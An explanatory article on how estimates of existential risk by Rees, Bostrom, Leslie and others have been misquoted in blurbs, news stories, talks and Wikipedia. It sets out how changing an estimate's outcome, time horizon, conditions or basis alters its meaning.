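# How headline estimates of existential risk spread through media, advocacy and politics

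## What an estimate of existential risk has to specify

An existential risk is a risk that humanity permanently loses its future, most obviously by dying out. Researchers who use the term write mostly about nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Academic interest in these dangers grew in the early 2000s, and research centres at Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere have since made the subject a small field.

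A few scholars have put a single number on the total danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a probability of at least 25% in 2002, the astronomer Martin Rees gave fifty-fifty odds in 2003, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave one in six in 2020. Journalists, campaigners and politicians have kept repeating these numbers, often as headline figures, meaning single probabilities repeated without the text that defined them.

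The three estimates answer different questions. Rees was writing about whether present civilisation survives to 2100, Bostrom about existential disaster at any future time, and Ord about existential catastrophe within a hundred years. To compare such numbers, or to notice that a newspaper has changed one, a reader has to know the outcome, the horizon (the period the probability covers), the conditions the author assumed, and the basis for the number.

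### The outcome

Human extinction is the death of every human being. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that hit the Earth 66 million years ago, might cause it. However, some scholars expect a few populations to survive such an impact, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025).

Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of complex society worldwide. *Civilizational collapse*, a reference entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good), adds that the decline has to last a long time. A pandemic that knocked out food, water, power and policing everywhere could cause it, and the survivors might or might not rebuild.

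Existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists three forms: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that humanity survives but most future people live badly.

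Global catastrophe is the loosest of the four terms. It usually means a worldwide disaster short of extinction, though some writers count extinction as its extreme case. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths and another that starts at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. A nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, would pass either threshold. One team of modellers that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, which would still leave billions alive. Another team expects much less soot and milder effects.

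Every premature extinction is an existential catastrophe, so the probability of extinction cannot exceed the probability of existential catastrophe. A writer who replaces "existential catastrophe" with "extinction" but keeps the number therefore raises the claimed risk of extinction, unless the original author thought that dystopia and permanent collapse were impossible. A collapse counts as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never rebuild; otherwise it is a global catastrophe. Converting a probability of collapse into a probability of existential catastrophe therefore requires estimating the chance of recovery.

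Humanity's chance of recovering from a catastrophe is hard to judge even after the event. Bostrom's 2002 article *Existential Risks*, which set out an early definition of the term, classed a conventional world war or a decade of Nazi-style rule as horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. Greaves points out that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain whether it was an existential catastrophe. An estimate of existential catastrophe therefore includes a guess about the very long run, which an estimate of extinction does not need.

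US law defines "existential risk" more narrowly than Ord does. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), uses the term only for the potential for human extinction, while Ord also counts permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Two people can therefore give the same percentage for "existential risk" and disagree about which outcomes it covers.

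### The horizon

A probability without a period says very little. Given long enough, extinction is certain, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. The arithmetic for moving between periods is simple if the risk is the same every year. Call the yearly risk r. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in those n years is

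P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The same equation turned round gives the yearly risk behind a longer-term figure:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A one-in-six risk over a century is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 0.18%, because the hundredth root of 5/6, the chance of survival, is about 0.9982. Aird (2020), a public database of existential risk estimates converted to common periods, lists 0.19% because its compiler first rounded one in six up to 17%.

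The philosopher John Leslie gave a risk of at least 30% over five centuries. If the risk is the same in each century, that is at least about 6.9% per century, since the fifth root of 0.7 is about 0.931. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 review of climate economics, used a yearly risk of 0.1% in its calculations. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, which is a risk of about 9.5% per century.

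| Figure as stated | Per year | Per century | Over five centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six over a century | 0.18% | 16.7% | 59.8% |
| At least 30% over five centuries (taken as 30%) | 0.07% | 6.9% | 30% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 9.5% | 39.4% |

The 30% figure sounds like the most serious of the three but is the least serious. The table also shows that multiplying the risk per period by the number of periods overstates the total. A one-in-six risk per century does not add up to 83% over five centuries, because a catastrophe in the first century would leave nothing at risk in the later ones. The error is slight for small risks (10% instead of 9.5% in the last row) and grows as the risks increase.

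Institutions choose their time horizons for their own reasons. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024), who wrote the first assessment under the American Act for the research organisation RAND, used the 30-year horizon that Congress had set. Ord's estimate of one in six would fall to about 5.3% over 30 years, with no change in his view of the danger.

All of these conversions assume that the risk is constant, but there is no particular reason it should be. Suppose the whole one in six falls within a 20-year period when some dangerous technology is new and nobody yet controls it well. The risk in those years is about 0.9% a year, five times the average, and the following century may be quite safe. The figure for the century is the same in both cases, but the figures for next year and for the next 500 years are very different. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify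 the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) surveys 66 sources on the probability of such disasters. It lists the spread of risk over time, whether even or in peaks and troughs, as one reason why similar arguments produce widely different estimates.

Assuming the wrong pattern in time can produce a confident error. Six earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, roughly 22 years apart. Seismologists used that pattern to predict the next one for 1988, but it came in 2004. They wrongly expected earthquakes at regular intervals, which is the opposite of assuming an even risk over time, but under either assumption the estimate depends a good deal on what is assumed about timing.

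### The conditions

Some estimates are conditional, meaning they give the probability of a catastrophe only if something else happens first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war this century is 20%, and that such a war would have a 1% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. The existential risk from nuclear war is then 0.2%. Quoting the 1% as "the risk from nuclear war" makes that risk look five times too large, and quoting the 20% makes it look 100 times too large. Aird keeps conditional estimates on a separate sheet for this reason, and warns that it is often hard to tell what an author was assuming.

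The most common condition is how hard people will work to reduce the risk, and authors often leave it unstated. They may assume that governments will do nothing new, carry on as they are, or respond seriously as the danger becomes clear. Beard and colleagues treat the figures in their survey as "business as usual" estimates unless they have reason not to, meaning that people keep working to reduce each risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this assumption generally overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better government, but they acknowledge that economic growth could increase risk by making global systems more fragile.

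A frightening estimate may lead people to act, and their action may make the estimate wrong. But if the author meant "unless we act", a century without disaster would not count against the estimate.

### The basis: frequency and credence

If someone tosses a coin a thousand times, the share of heads is a frequency, and anyone who doubts it can toss the coin again. Tomorrow happens only once, so a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain tomorrow is a credence, a degree of belief based on charts, models and records of similar days. It can still be tested indirectly, by checking whether it rained on about 70% of all the days for which that forecaster gave a 70% chance.

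Estimates of existential risk are mostly credences, or degrees of belief, and they can't be checked against outcomes as ordinary forecasts can. The astronomer Carl Sagan said that theories about the end of the world "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". It is also unclear whether skill at forecasting nearer events carries over. Beard and colleagues report that the best forecasters in a large American tournament did markedly worse on questions more than 12 months ahead.

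Past frequencies help in estimating the risk from natural hazards. One team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000, or below about 1 in 8,700 per century. But the estimate also assumes that the past is a fair guide to a world of power grids and global supply chains, which one critic doubts. Any such record is also biased, because nobody would be here to study a past in which humanity had died out.

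When there is no record of an event, researchers build models. For example, they may break a nuclear war into a chain of smaller steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities. The result looks more objective than a personal opinion, but it may not be. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of the risk that laboratory research on influenza will start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

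A survey combines many people's probability estimates, so its result depends on the choice of average. In July 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median probability of 1% that no human would be alive on 1 January 2100. The mean of the same answers, according to Aird, was 8%. A journalist could report either figure as the forecasters' view.

The last basis is one person's judgement. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they surveyed relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or formal argument. They rate this method very low for handling uncertainty. Yet the estimates with the weakest support may spread most widely. Beard and colleagues observe that journalists and policymakers receive such estimates well, especially from a famous academic, and that people often seem more willing to accept the judgement of one known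 individual than a collective judgement that includes it.

### What the number was for

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on what its author wants to use it for. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, an earlier working paper by two of the same researchers, distinguish between prediction, ranking risks and coordination. Prediction needs an accurate value, because an insurer or a government weighing costs against benefits will multiply by it. Ranking needs only the right order, which would stay the same if every figure were ten times too high. Coordination needs even less accuracy. A rough number that enough people accept can serve as a placeholder while they do other work, or can raise awareness among audiences who insist on a figure whether or not one is appropriate.

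An estimate can mislead when it is used for a purpose other than the one it was made for. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed, "for the purposes of this model", that a pandemic arising from certain laboratory research would have a one in ten thousand chance of causing existential catastrophe. They wanted a realistic lower bound, low enough that the case for more safety work would hold even for sceptics. That is sensible for their argument, but the figure would be misleading as a forecast because it is deliberately low. According to Rowe and Beard, the engineer Martin Hellman went further and understated the probability of nuclear war so that more people would take his figure seriously. The Stern Review used its 0.1% figure to help set the rate at which economists discount the future.

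Rowe and Beard complain that policymakers and the media tend to turn a range into a single prediction by taking its middle or one of its ends. They cite an estimate, held with 90% confidence, that the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7%. At a constant rate, the low end comes to 0.1% per century and the high end to 99.9%. The midpoint, about 3.5% a year, would make war in the next hundred years 97% likely. That figure would make a startling headline, but the analysts had concluded only that very little could be ruled out.

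Rowe and Beard advise authors to state the purpose of a probability along with the probability itself. Few headlines have room for that, so the reader has to go back to the original and ask:

1. **Outcome:** what exactly would have to happen, and would it have to be permanent?
2. **Horizon:** by what date, or over how many years?
3. **Conditions:** what does the author assume about other events and about human efforts to reduce the risk?
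4. **Basis:** is the number a frequency, a model's output, a survey result or a credence, how sure was its author, and what was it for?

A retelling that changes an estimate's outcome, horizon, condition or basis changes its meaning, even if the number stays the same. In 1996 Leslie put the probability that the human race avoids extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 percent". The outcome is extinction, the horizon is 500 years, and that sentence includes no condition. The basis is a philosopher's credence, which took as its starting point the doomsday argument, a statistical inference from our own place in human history. Shortening the estimate to "a 30% chance of human extinction" keeps the outcome but drops both the five centuries and the "perhaps as high as", which made 30% the minimum risk. A reader who assumes the usual horizon of a century will then take the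 risk to be 30%, more than four times the 6.9% per century that the original figure implies at a constant rate.

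## 2003: "Fifty-fifty" moves from civilisation to the human species

Later retellings of Martin Rees's estimate usually kept the number and the century, but often replaced the survival of civilisation with the survival of the human species. Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal (an honorary title), published a short book in 2003 on the dangers of new technology. In its best-known sentence, he put the odds that "our present civilisation on Earth" will last to the end of the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, quotes the full sentence, including the opening "I think".

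Rees's estimate is for the end of present civilisation by 2100, and he attaches no conditions to it. "No better than" means he puts the risk at 50% or higher, and "I think" shows that the number is his own degree of belief. A constant yearly risk of about 0.7% would give a 50% risk over 97 years.

The sentence gives no probability of human extinction. If a war or a plague destroyed every modern state but left a billion people living by subsistence farming, the human species would have survived even though civilisation, by Rees's test, had not.

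### Rees's grounds for the figure

Rees (2003) summarised the argument in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, two weeks before the book came out in Britain. In the twentieth century, only the few people in charge of nuclear arsenals could cause destruction on a vast scale. Biotechnology and computing might give ordinary citizens a similar power. If millions of people each controlled a doomsday machine, one irrational act or mistake could kill everybody.

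Rees thought this extreme might be too unstable ever to come about. But long before technology got that far, he expected millions of people to have the means to cause disasters as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the day, so that one embittered loner would be enough to cause one. News coverage and the knowledge that nobody could prevent the next attack would amplify the shock until "society corrodes and regresses".

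That route to collapse leaves plenty of survivors. A bet that Rees made in 2002 also suggests the scale he had in mind. According to Turney's (2003) review for The Independent, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, Rees staked $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. A million deaths is a tenth of the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites.

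Still, readers had some reason to think the book was about extinction. Rees also discussed physics experiments that might conceivably destroy the planet, and in the essay he warned that the next few generations could foreclose life's "human and posthuman future". But his fifty-fifty estimate applied to civilisation.

### Titles, subtitles and blurbs

Rees called the book *Our Final Century?*. His British publisher, Heinemann, removed the question mark, and his American publisher, Basic Books, changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. Rees has told this story for years as a joke against publishers, including to the blogger and investor Joichi Ito at a dinner in January 2004. *Sir Martin Rees on global warming and other things* (Ito, 2004) also correctly reports the odds as a 50/50 chance that "our civilization" would end this century. Heinemann removed the question mark late. Rees's April essay,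 which appeared less than a fortnight before the book, still includes it.

The subtitles did more to change the estimate. *Apocalypse Now*, the philosopher A. C. Grayling's review of the British hardback, lists the subtitle as "Will The Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?" In August, *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003) gave a different one, "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", for a Heinemann edition with the same price and page count. Tickell thought that the publishers "clearly want to make our hair stand on end". The second subtitle is also on the 2004 paperback of *Our Final Century*. It puts the number beside "humanity", which some readers will take to mean human society and others every living person.

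Basic Books published the American hardback of Rees's *Our Final Hour* in March 2003. Its blurb repeats his sentence almost word for word, but removes the ambiguity by replacing "our present civilisation on Earth" with "our species". The British blurb, which an Australian bookseller reproduces under the subtitle *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, also gives "our species" a 50/50 chance. The Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, advertised Rees's 2003 talk, *Our Final Century*, in nearly identical words, so its organisers probably copied the publisher's text.

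### How the press worded it

Journalists were less consistent. In the BBC News profile *Sir Martin Rees: Prophet of doom?*, Walker (2003) opened by giving "the human race" a 50/50 chance of surviving another century. A few paragraphs later he quoted Rees on "our present civilisation", apparently seeing no conflict between the two. The introduction to *Doom and Gloom by 2100* (Wakefield, 2004), a Scientific American profile, referred only to civilisation.

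| Where | Date | What has an even chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| American publisher's description | Book published March 2003 | "our species" |
| BBC News (Walker) | 25 April 2003 | "the human race", then "our present civilisation" in Rees's words |
| The Independent (Turney) | 29 April 2003 | "our civilisation" |
| Hay Festival notice | 2003 | "our species" |
| Times Higher Education (Tickell) | 22 August 2003 | "our present civilisation", quoting Rees |
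| Scientific American (Wakefield) | July 2004 | "civilization" |

In this small sample, the people selling the book or a ticket wrote "species", and the two reviewers wrote "civilisation". Grayling, who also reviewed the book, put humankind's chance of getting through the century at about half, "at least without one or more major catastrophes". His sentence supports both readings, because the first part is about extinction and the second would cover a single very bad war.

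### Early doubts about the number

Turney found the figure "eye-catching, but pretty much guesswork". He described most of the dangers in the book as "zero-infinity" risks, which combine a very small chance with enormous harm. A dozen very small chances do not add up to 50%, and Turney's explanation for the high figure was that a few deranged people might now "skew the odds" by causing such disasters on purpose. If so, most of the 50% depends on a guess about how often people will misuse technologies that hardly existed in 2003, and past frequencies are little help in making that guess.

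In June 2017 the publisher of the magazine Vision asked Rees for the basis of his fifty-fifty calculation. "Well, we can't really calculate it," he replied, according to Hulme in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*. Scientific American's introduction had stated that Rees "calculates" the odds. It kept the outcome but made the basis sound far stronger than it was.

Tickell objected to the pessimism. He accepted that population growth, pollution and climate change were getting worse, but did not think that they put civilisation or the species at risk. He took terrorism and scientific accidents more seriously as direct threats. He nevertheless had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people had recognised the problems. This was a disagreement between two personal judgements, with no new evidence on either side, though Tickell did quote the estimate accurately. He also predicted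 that many readers would be sceptical because they remembered earlier failed prophecies of doom, a problem that the word "species" can only have made worse.

### Both readings survive

Both versions stayed in use. In Prospect's *Cosmic man* (2010), the interviewer applied the 50 per cent to "our civilisation" and reported that Rees stood by it. At about the same time, The Open University's audio series *Surviving the 21st Century* introduced him as the man who "famously said" that the human race had only a 50 per cent chance. In 2011 DNA India, previewing a science festival debate, said in a single sentence that the world was "likely to end in 90 years" and that civilisation had a 50 per cent chance of reaching 2100 without a man-made catastrophe. Those two claims also imply different odds, since "likely" ought to mean more than 50 per cent.

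The outcome being estimated can change between an article and its headline, as it did in Illing's (2018) interview for the American news site Vox, *Vox interviews Martin Rees*. Illing wrote that Rees "gave civilization a 50-50 chance" in 2003. Vox's headline was that Rees "gives humanity" those odds, in the present tense. Salon (2018) carried another outlet's rewrite of the interview, which also used "humanity" and the present tense. A reader of the rewrite would take a 15-year-old estimate about civilisation for a new warning about humankind.

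During the coronavirus pandemic The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, described Rees as a futurist who had predicted a 50 per cent chance of "humanity's demise". The headline also dropped the probability, calling him a "futurist who predicted extinction event". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge research centre that Rees co-founded, reproduced that headline on its website in *Coronavirus*. A podcast summary on CSER's site gives "human beings" a 50 per cent chance of surviving past 2100. Anyone checking the claim there would have good reason to believe, wrongly, that Rees's estimate was about the survival of the human species.

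### What Rees said later

Rees's plainest correction is in Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an earlier interview about the 2003 book. The interviewers remarked that survival odds of about 50-50 were "rather horrendous". "I mean odds of survival of civilization," Rees answered, adding that he thought it unlikely everyone would be wiped out. He described the outcome as a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, which is more exact than the book's famous sentence.

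Rees was nearly as clear in a lecture at Harvard in November 2014. In *Martin Rees: The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) recalled the book's theme and said, "I didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out." He argued that environmental damage, extreme climate change and the unintended effects of technology could cause catastrophic setbacks but were "strictly speaking not 'existential'". He did not rule out extinction, however, and said later in the lecture that there were no grounds for confidence that humanity could survive the worst that future technologies might bring.

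On other occasions he answered a question about extinction with a statement about civilisation, without pointing out the difference. Around 2012 the website io9 asked whether he had changed "the 50/50 odds for humanity's survival". "It's about the same," he said, and explained that he was worried about something that would "significantly set back civilization". The article's headline was about saving humanity from extinction. Most readers would remember "about the same", though a careful reader can work out what he meant.

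Rees's own wording also changed. In *Can we prevent the end of the world?*, a TED talk with more than a million views, Rees (2014) said there was "a 50 percent chance of a severe setback" to society. He introduced this as something he had said in his book. In 2017 he told Hulme that the risk of "a very severe setback to our civilization" by 2100 was at least 50 percent.

A severe setback is less extreme than the end of civilisation. Rees mentioned in the Harvard lecture that English villages kept functioning after the Black Death halved their populations. If the chance of a severe setback is 50%, the chance that civilisation ends must be lower, unless every such setback would end it. Rees may have become less pessimistic, or he may always have meant something like a nuclear war and described it more loosely over time. His statements to Prospect and io9 that the estimate had not changed make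 the second explanation more likely.

The period left to run was also getting shorter, so at a constant yearly risk, an even chance in 2003 would have fallen to about 45% by 2017 and 41% by 2026. Repeating "at least 50 percent" in 2017 was therefore slightly gloomier than the original, although a round number is too imprecise for the difference to mean much.

In 2018 Rees published *On the Future*, a broader book on similar themes. *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an Undark interview about the new book, described *Our Final Hour* as having given humanity "only a marginal chance" of surviving the century. This changed both Rees's fifty-fifty odds and the outcome they referred to. Rees replied that it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", but that we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks to our civilisation. His answer corrected the extinction reading but did not mention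 the fifty-fifty figure, so readers had to make that connection themselves.

Rees has not always been so careful. Lambert (2022), in *Martin Rees: "This could be our last century on Earth"*, quotes him telling the New Statesman that this may be the century "where we as humans destroy ourselves". That sounds like extinction, and the magazine chose a similar headline, though Rees gave no probability. More recently he has discussed particular dangers without repeating his fifty-fifty estimate. He told the podcast Keen On America that a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years was perhaps likelier than ever, and that he was very sceptical of scenarios in which AI takes over. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, reports that he is concerned about devastation and "societal breakdown that cascades globally".

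### Does the difference matter to the public?

A publisher could defend the word "species" by arguing that it makes little practical difference. Whether the odds refer to civilisation or to the species, a disaster worse than anything in living memory is as likely as not this century, and the obvious responses, such as stricter control of dangerous pathogens, are much the same. Rees told Vision that greater awareness was the first step. In Rowe and Beard's terms, the figure therefore serves to coordinate action, which requires less accuracy than forecasting.

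The defence is somewhat persuasive for a reader deciding whether to worry at all, but much less so for one who wants to know how many people might die. In the Harvard lecture, Rees argued that a pandemic could overwhelm hospitals and so break down modern societies after killing only "a fraction of one percent" of people. One percent of today's population is about 80 million people. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, at least a hundred times as many.

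Applying Rees's 50% risk of civilisational collapse to human extinction, as the blurbs do, assumes that every collapse would kill everyone, which Rees explicitly thought unlikely. If, for example, one collapse in ten would kill everyone, the 50% would imply a 5% risk of extinction. If the proportion were one in a hundred, the risk would be 0.5%.

Rees is also unlikely to have treated the two outcomes as interchangeable. In the TED talk he borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, between a disaster that kills 90 percent of humanity and one that kills everybody. He said some people would call the second 10 percent worse, but he considered it "incomparably worse" because it would also prevent everything that might come after us. He went on to say that we should not accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, and the 50 percent risk that the blurbs attribute to him is 500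 million times as large.

The two readings also call for different preparations. Food reserves, spare transformers and plans for restarting a power grid are useful only if there are survivors, so a government that believed the extinction version would shift money from recovery to prevention. Once someone lists Rees's number next to Bostrom's, which is about existential disaster, readers will naturally assume that both men were estimating the same thing.

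## 2002 to 2020: "25%" and the lists that mixed different outcomes

Bostrom published his estimate a year before Rees did, and he was vaguer about when the disaster might come. The estimate appears near the end of his 2002 article *Existential Risks*, after a long list of ways the future could go wrong. Bostrom first argued that, on the evidence, any reasonable person should consider the chance of an eventual "existential disaster" substantial. He then gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be a mistake to put this probability below 25%, and added that the best estimate "may be considerably higher".

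### A minimum with no end date

Bostrom gave 25% as the lowest figure he thought reasonable. Shortening his sentence to "a 25% chance" presents that minimum as his best guess and makes him sound less worried than he was.

Replacing "existential disaster" with "extinction" errs in the other direction. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into anything more advanced. In a "shriek", humanity's advanced descendants achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible. In a "whimper", they gradually lose whatever made their lives valuable. He also counted a permanent failure to develop technology as an existential disaster. A reader could therefore accept the 25% and still expect people to survive for a very long time.

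Adding "this century" is the most serious change, because Bostrom gave no date. He did mention "a couple of centuries or less" in the next paragraph, but only to explain which dangers were greatest over that period. His catalogue also includes an attack by an extraterrestrial civilisation, which he considered highly unlikely in the near future. A 25% risk spread evenly over a thousand years, for example, would come to about 2.8% per century.

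A 25% risk over all time can't be converted into a constant yearly rate, because even a tiny constant risk adds up to near certainty if it lasts long enough. Anyone who puts the all-time total at 25% must therefore expect the yearly risk to fall. That might happen if humanity spread to other planets or learned to control its most dangerous technologies.

Bostrom's argument didn't depend on the exact figure. He wrote in the next sentence that even a probability of about 1% would merit very serious attention, because so much was at stake. He wanted other academics to study existential risk, and complained that they had published more on the life of the dung fly.

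### Four authors in one list

In a 2006 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom listed his own figure with the views of Leslie, Rees and the American judge Richard Posner. He gave much the same list that year in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference about future artificial intelligence, according to IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). He was careful in the essay about what each author had estimated, but much less so in the talk.

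| Author | Original estimate | Bostrom's essay, 2006 | Bostrom's talk, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | At least 30%, extinction, five centuries | Over 30%, extinction, 500 years | 30%, 500 years |
| Rees | At least 50%, end of present civilisation, by 2100 | Rees's sentence, nearly complete | 50%, 100 years |
| Posner | No number | Risk "greater than is commonly supposed" | "Significant risk" |
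| Bostrom | At least 25%, existential disaster, no end date | At least 25%, no end date | 25% |

In the talk, Bostrom introduced the list as a set of opinions about existential risk, so his audience would naturally have taken Rees's 50% to be one. Yet he knew what Rees had written, since he quoted it correctly in the essay. A speaker with many slides to get through can change what an estimate means by leaving words out, even when no careless journalist or eager publisher is involved.

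Leslie's estimate also changed in tone. In the original sentence, which Aird quotes, Leslie called the probability of avoiding extinction for five centuries "encouragingly high". Bostrom listed the same judgement as a risk, which made it read as a warning.

Bostrom acknowledged that the numbers were weak. He told the conference that they were "really grabbed from a hat, to some extent", and in both the talk and the essay he noted a publication bias, in that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. He still concluded in the essay that everybody who had seriously looked at the issue agreed that the risks were considerable. The publication bias undercuts that conclusion, because someone who looked and found little to worry about would probably not have written a book. The estimates also agreed less than his conclusion suggests. Leslie's works out at about 7%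 per century for extinction, while Rees's was at least 50% for something much less extreme.

In the essay, Bostrom also slightly changes the outcome in his own argument. In 2002 he said a 1% risk of existential disaster would be worth taking seriously. In 2006 he said this of a 5% or 1% probability "of extinction". The argument holds for either outcome, but a reader would reasonably conclude that the 25% a few lines earlier was also about extinction.

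### The 2008 conference survey

For several years these lists contained only individual opinions. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom led, held a conference on global catastrophic risks and gave participants an informal questionnaire asking for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists the median answers for eight causes, with separate figures for at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. The median for extinction from all causes together was 19%.

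The report plots each answer as a grey dot but does not give the number of people who answered. Bostrom later described them as mainly academic experts on various global catastrophic risks. People who travel to a conference about catastrophes are likely to take them more seriously than other academics do, so the median may reflect who attended as much as it reflects the risk.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, which would make the medians too high. They also expected several biases to have affected the answers, including unpacking bias. People show this bias when they give an event a higher probability after seeing a list of the separate ways it could happen, and the questionnaire gave respondents such a list.

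The survey also shows how much an estimate can depend on the outcome. The median chance that a single natural pandemic would kill at least a million people was 60%. For a billion deaths it was 5%, and for extinction 0.05%, 1,200 times lower than for a million deaths. For superintelligent AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were both 5%, which suggests that the typical respondent thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. A writer who reported the chance of a billion deaths as the chance of extinction would therefore overstate the pandemic estimate by a factor of 100 but report the AI estimate correctly.

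The overall figure of 19% has its own row in the results and is not the sum of the others. The eight medians for extinction add up to about 17.6%, but that total counts nuclear war twice, because respondents also estimated the deaths from all wars. Medians for separate risks also need not add up to the median for the overall risk. Respondents may also have been thinking of dangers that the questionnaire left out, such as climate change and asteroids, which several respondents suggested.

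### "Fairly typical"

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a preprint of an article that *Global Policy* published in 2013, Bostrom (2012) wrote that estimates of 10–20% total existential risk this century were "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". He added that such estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement, and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

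A footnote cites the 2008 survey, which had a median of 19%, and the Stern Review's yearly risk of 0.1%, which comes to 9.5% over a century. These figures nearly match the two ends of Bostrom's range, but neither supports the sentence very well. Both are for extinction, while the sentence is about the broader category of existential risk, so at best they suggest a minimum. Stern's number was also a modelling assumption in a calculation about climate policy, so it is hard to count the Stern Review "among those who have examined the issue". That leaves the 2008 survey, an informal poll that Bostrom himself said might not represent the wider expert community.

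The footnote also leaves out all the earlier individual estimates. Rees's 50% would have been far above the range. Leslie's 30%, converted to a risk per century by assuming a constant rate, would have been somewhat below it. Bostrom's own 25% had no time horizon, so the footnote could not include it.

Bostrom's "not less than 25%" in 2002 was his own minimum for all future time, while the "10–20%" in his 2013 paper described other people's estimates for one century. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show whether he had become more optimistic. Magazine coverage of the 2013 paper narrowed the outcome again. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* presented the paper's question as whether humanity could survive the next century, although Bostrom was also writing about futures in which it survives and never fulfils its potential.

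### From Wikipedia to Vox

The conference survey reached a much larger audience through Wikipedia. An older version of the article *Global catastrophic risk* put the results in a table, with 19% at the top and the eight causes below. Its editors included only the extinction figures, leaving out the columns for a million and a billion deaths. They did caution readers to treat the results skeptically, and noted that the survey left out climate change and that its participants were probably biased.

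By October 2021, the caution in Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* article was shorter. It mentioned "the survey's limitations" and the grain of salt, but did not explain the limitations. The article also described the survey as one "of experts", where Sandberg and Bostrom had written "participants".

The list of other estimates below the table is better than readers might expect from a crowd-written source. Its introduction states that the figures cover existential risk, extinction risk or a global collapse of civilisation. The entry for Rees correctly refers to civilisation, and the one for Bostrom quotes his whole sentence and describes it as an estimate "over the long term". One entry, a survey of AI experts, is conditional on someone building human-level AI, so it does not measure the same thing as the unconditional figures around it.

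The list's clearest mistake is an arithmetic error in converting Leslie's 30% over five centuries to "around 9% per century, on average". At a constant rate, the correct figure is about 6.9%. Dividing 30 by five gives 6%, so that shortcut does not explain the error either. A risk of 9% per century would add up to about 38% over five centuries. The conversion was presumably meant to help readers compare Leslie with the others, but it made him look about a third more pessimistic than his number implies.

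Journalists made similar comparisons in articles. One in the online magazine Vice called Stern's 9.5% "actually quite low" compared with other estimates, citing the survey's 19% and Rees's 50:50. The writer named each outcome correctly, but Rees's odds were about civilisation, so they cannot show that an estimate of extinction is low.

In July 2018 the American news site Vox published an article by the poker player Liv Boeree that gave a "5 to 19 percent chance" of complete human extinction by the end of the century. The wording is preserved in *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* (2018), a post on the EA Forum whose author was trying to trace such numbers. The 19% came from the conference survey, which Boeree cited, but the post's author could not find the source of the 5%.

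The 5% may have come from the same survey, where it was the highest median for any single cause. If so, the range runs from the risk of one kind of disaster to the risk of all of them together, and a reader would wrongly take it for a range of expert opinion about the total. This is only a guess, because a number as round as 5% could have come from another source.

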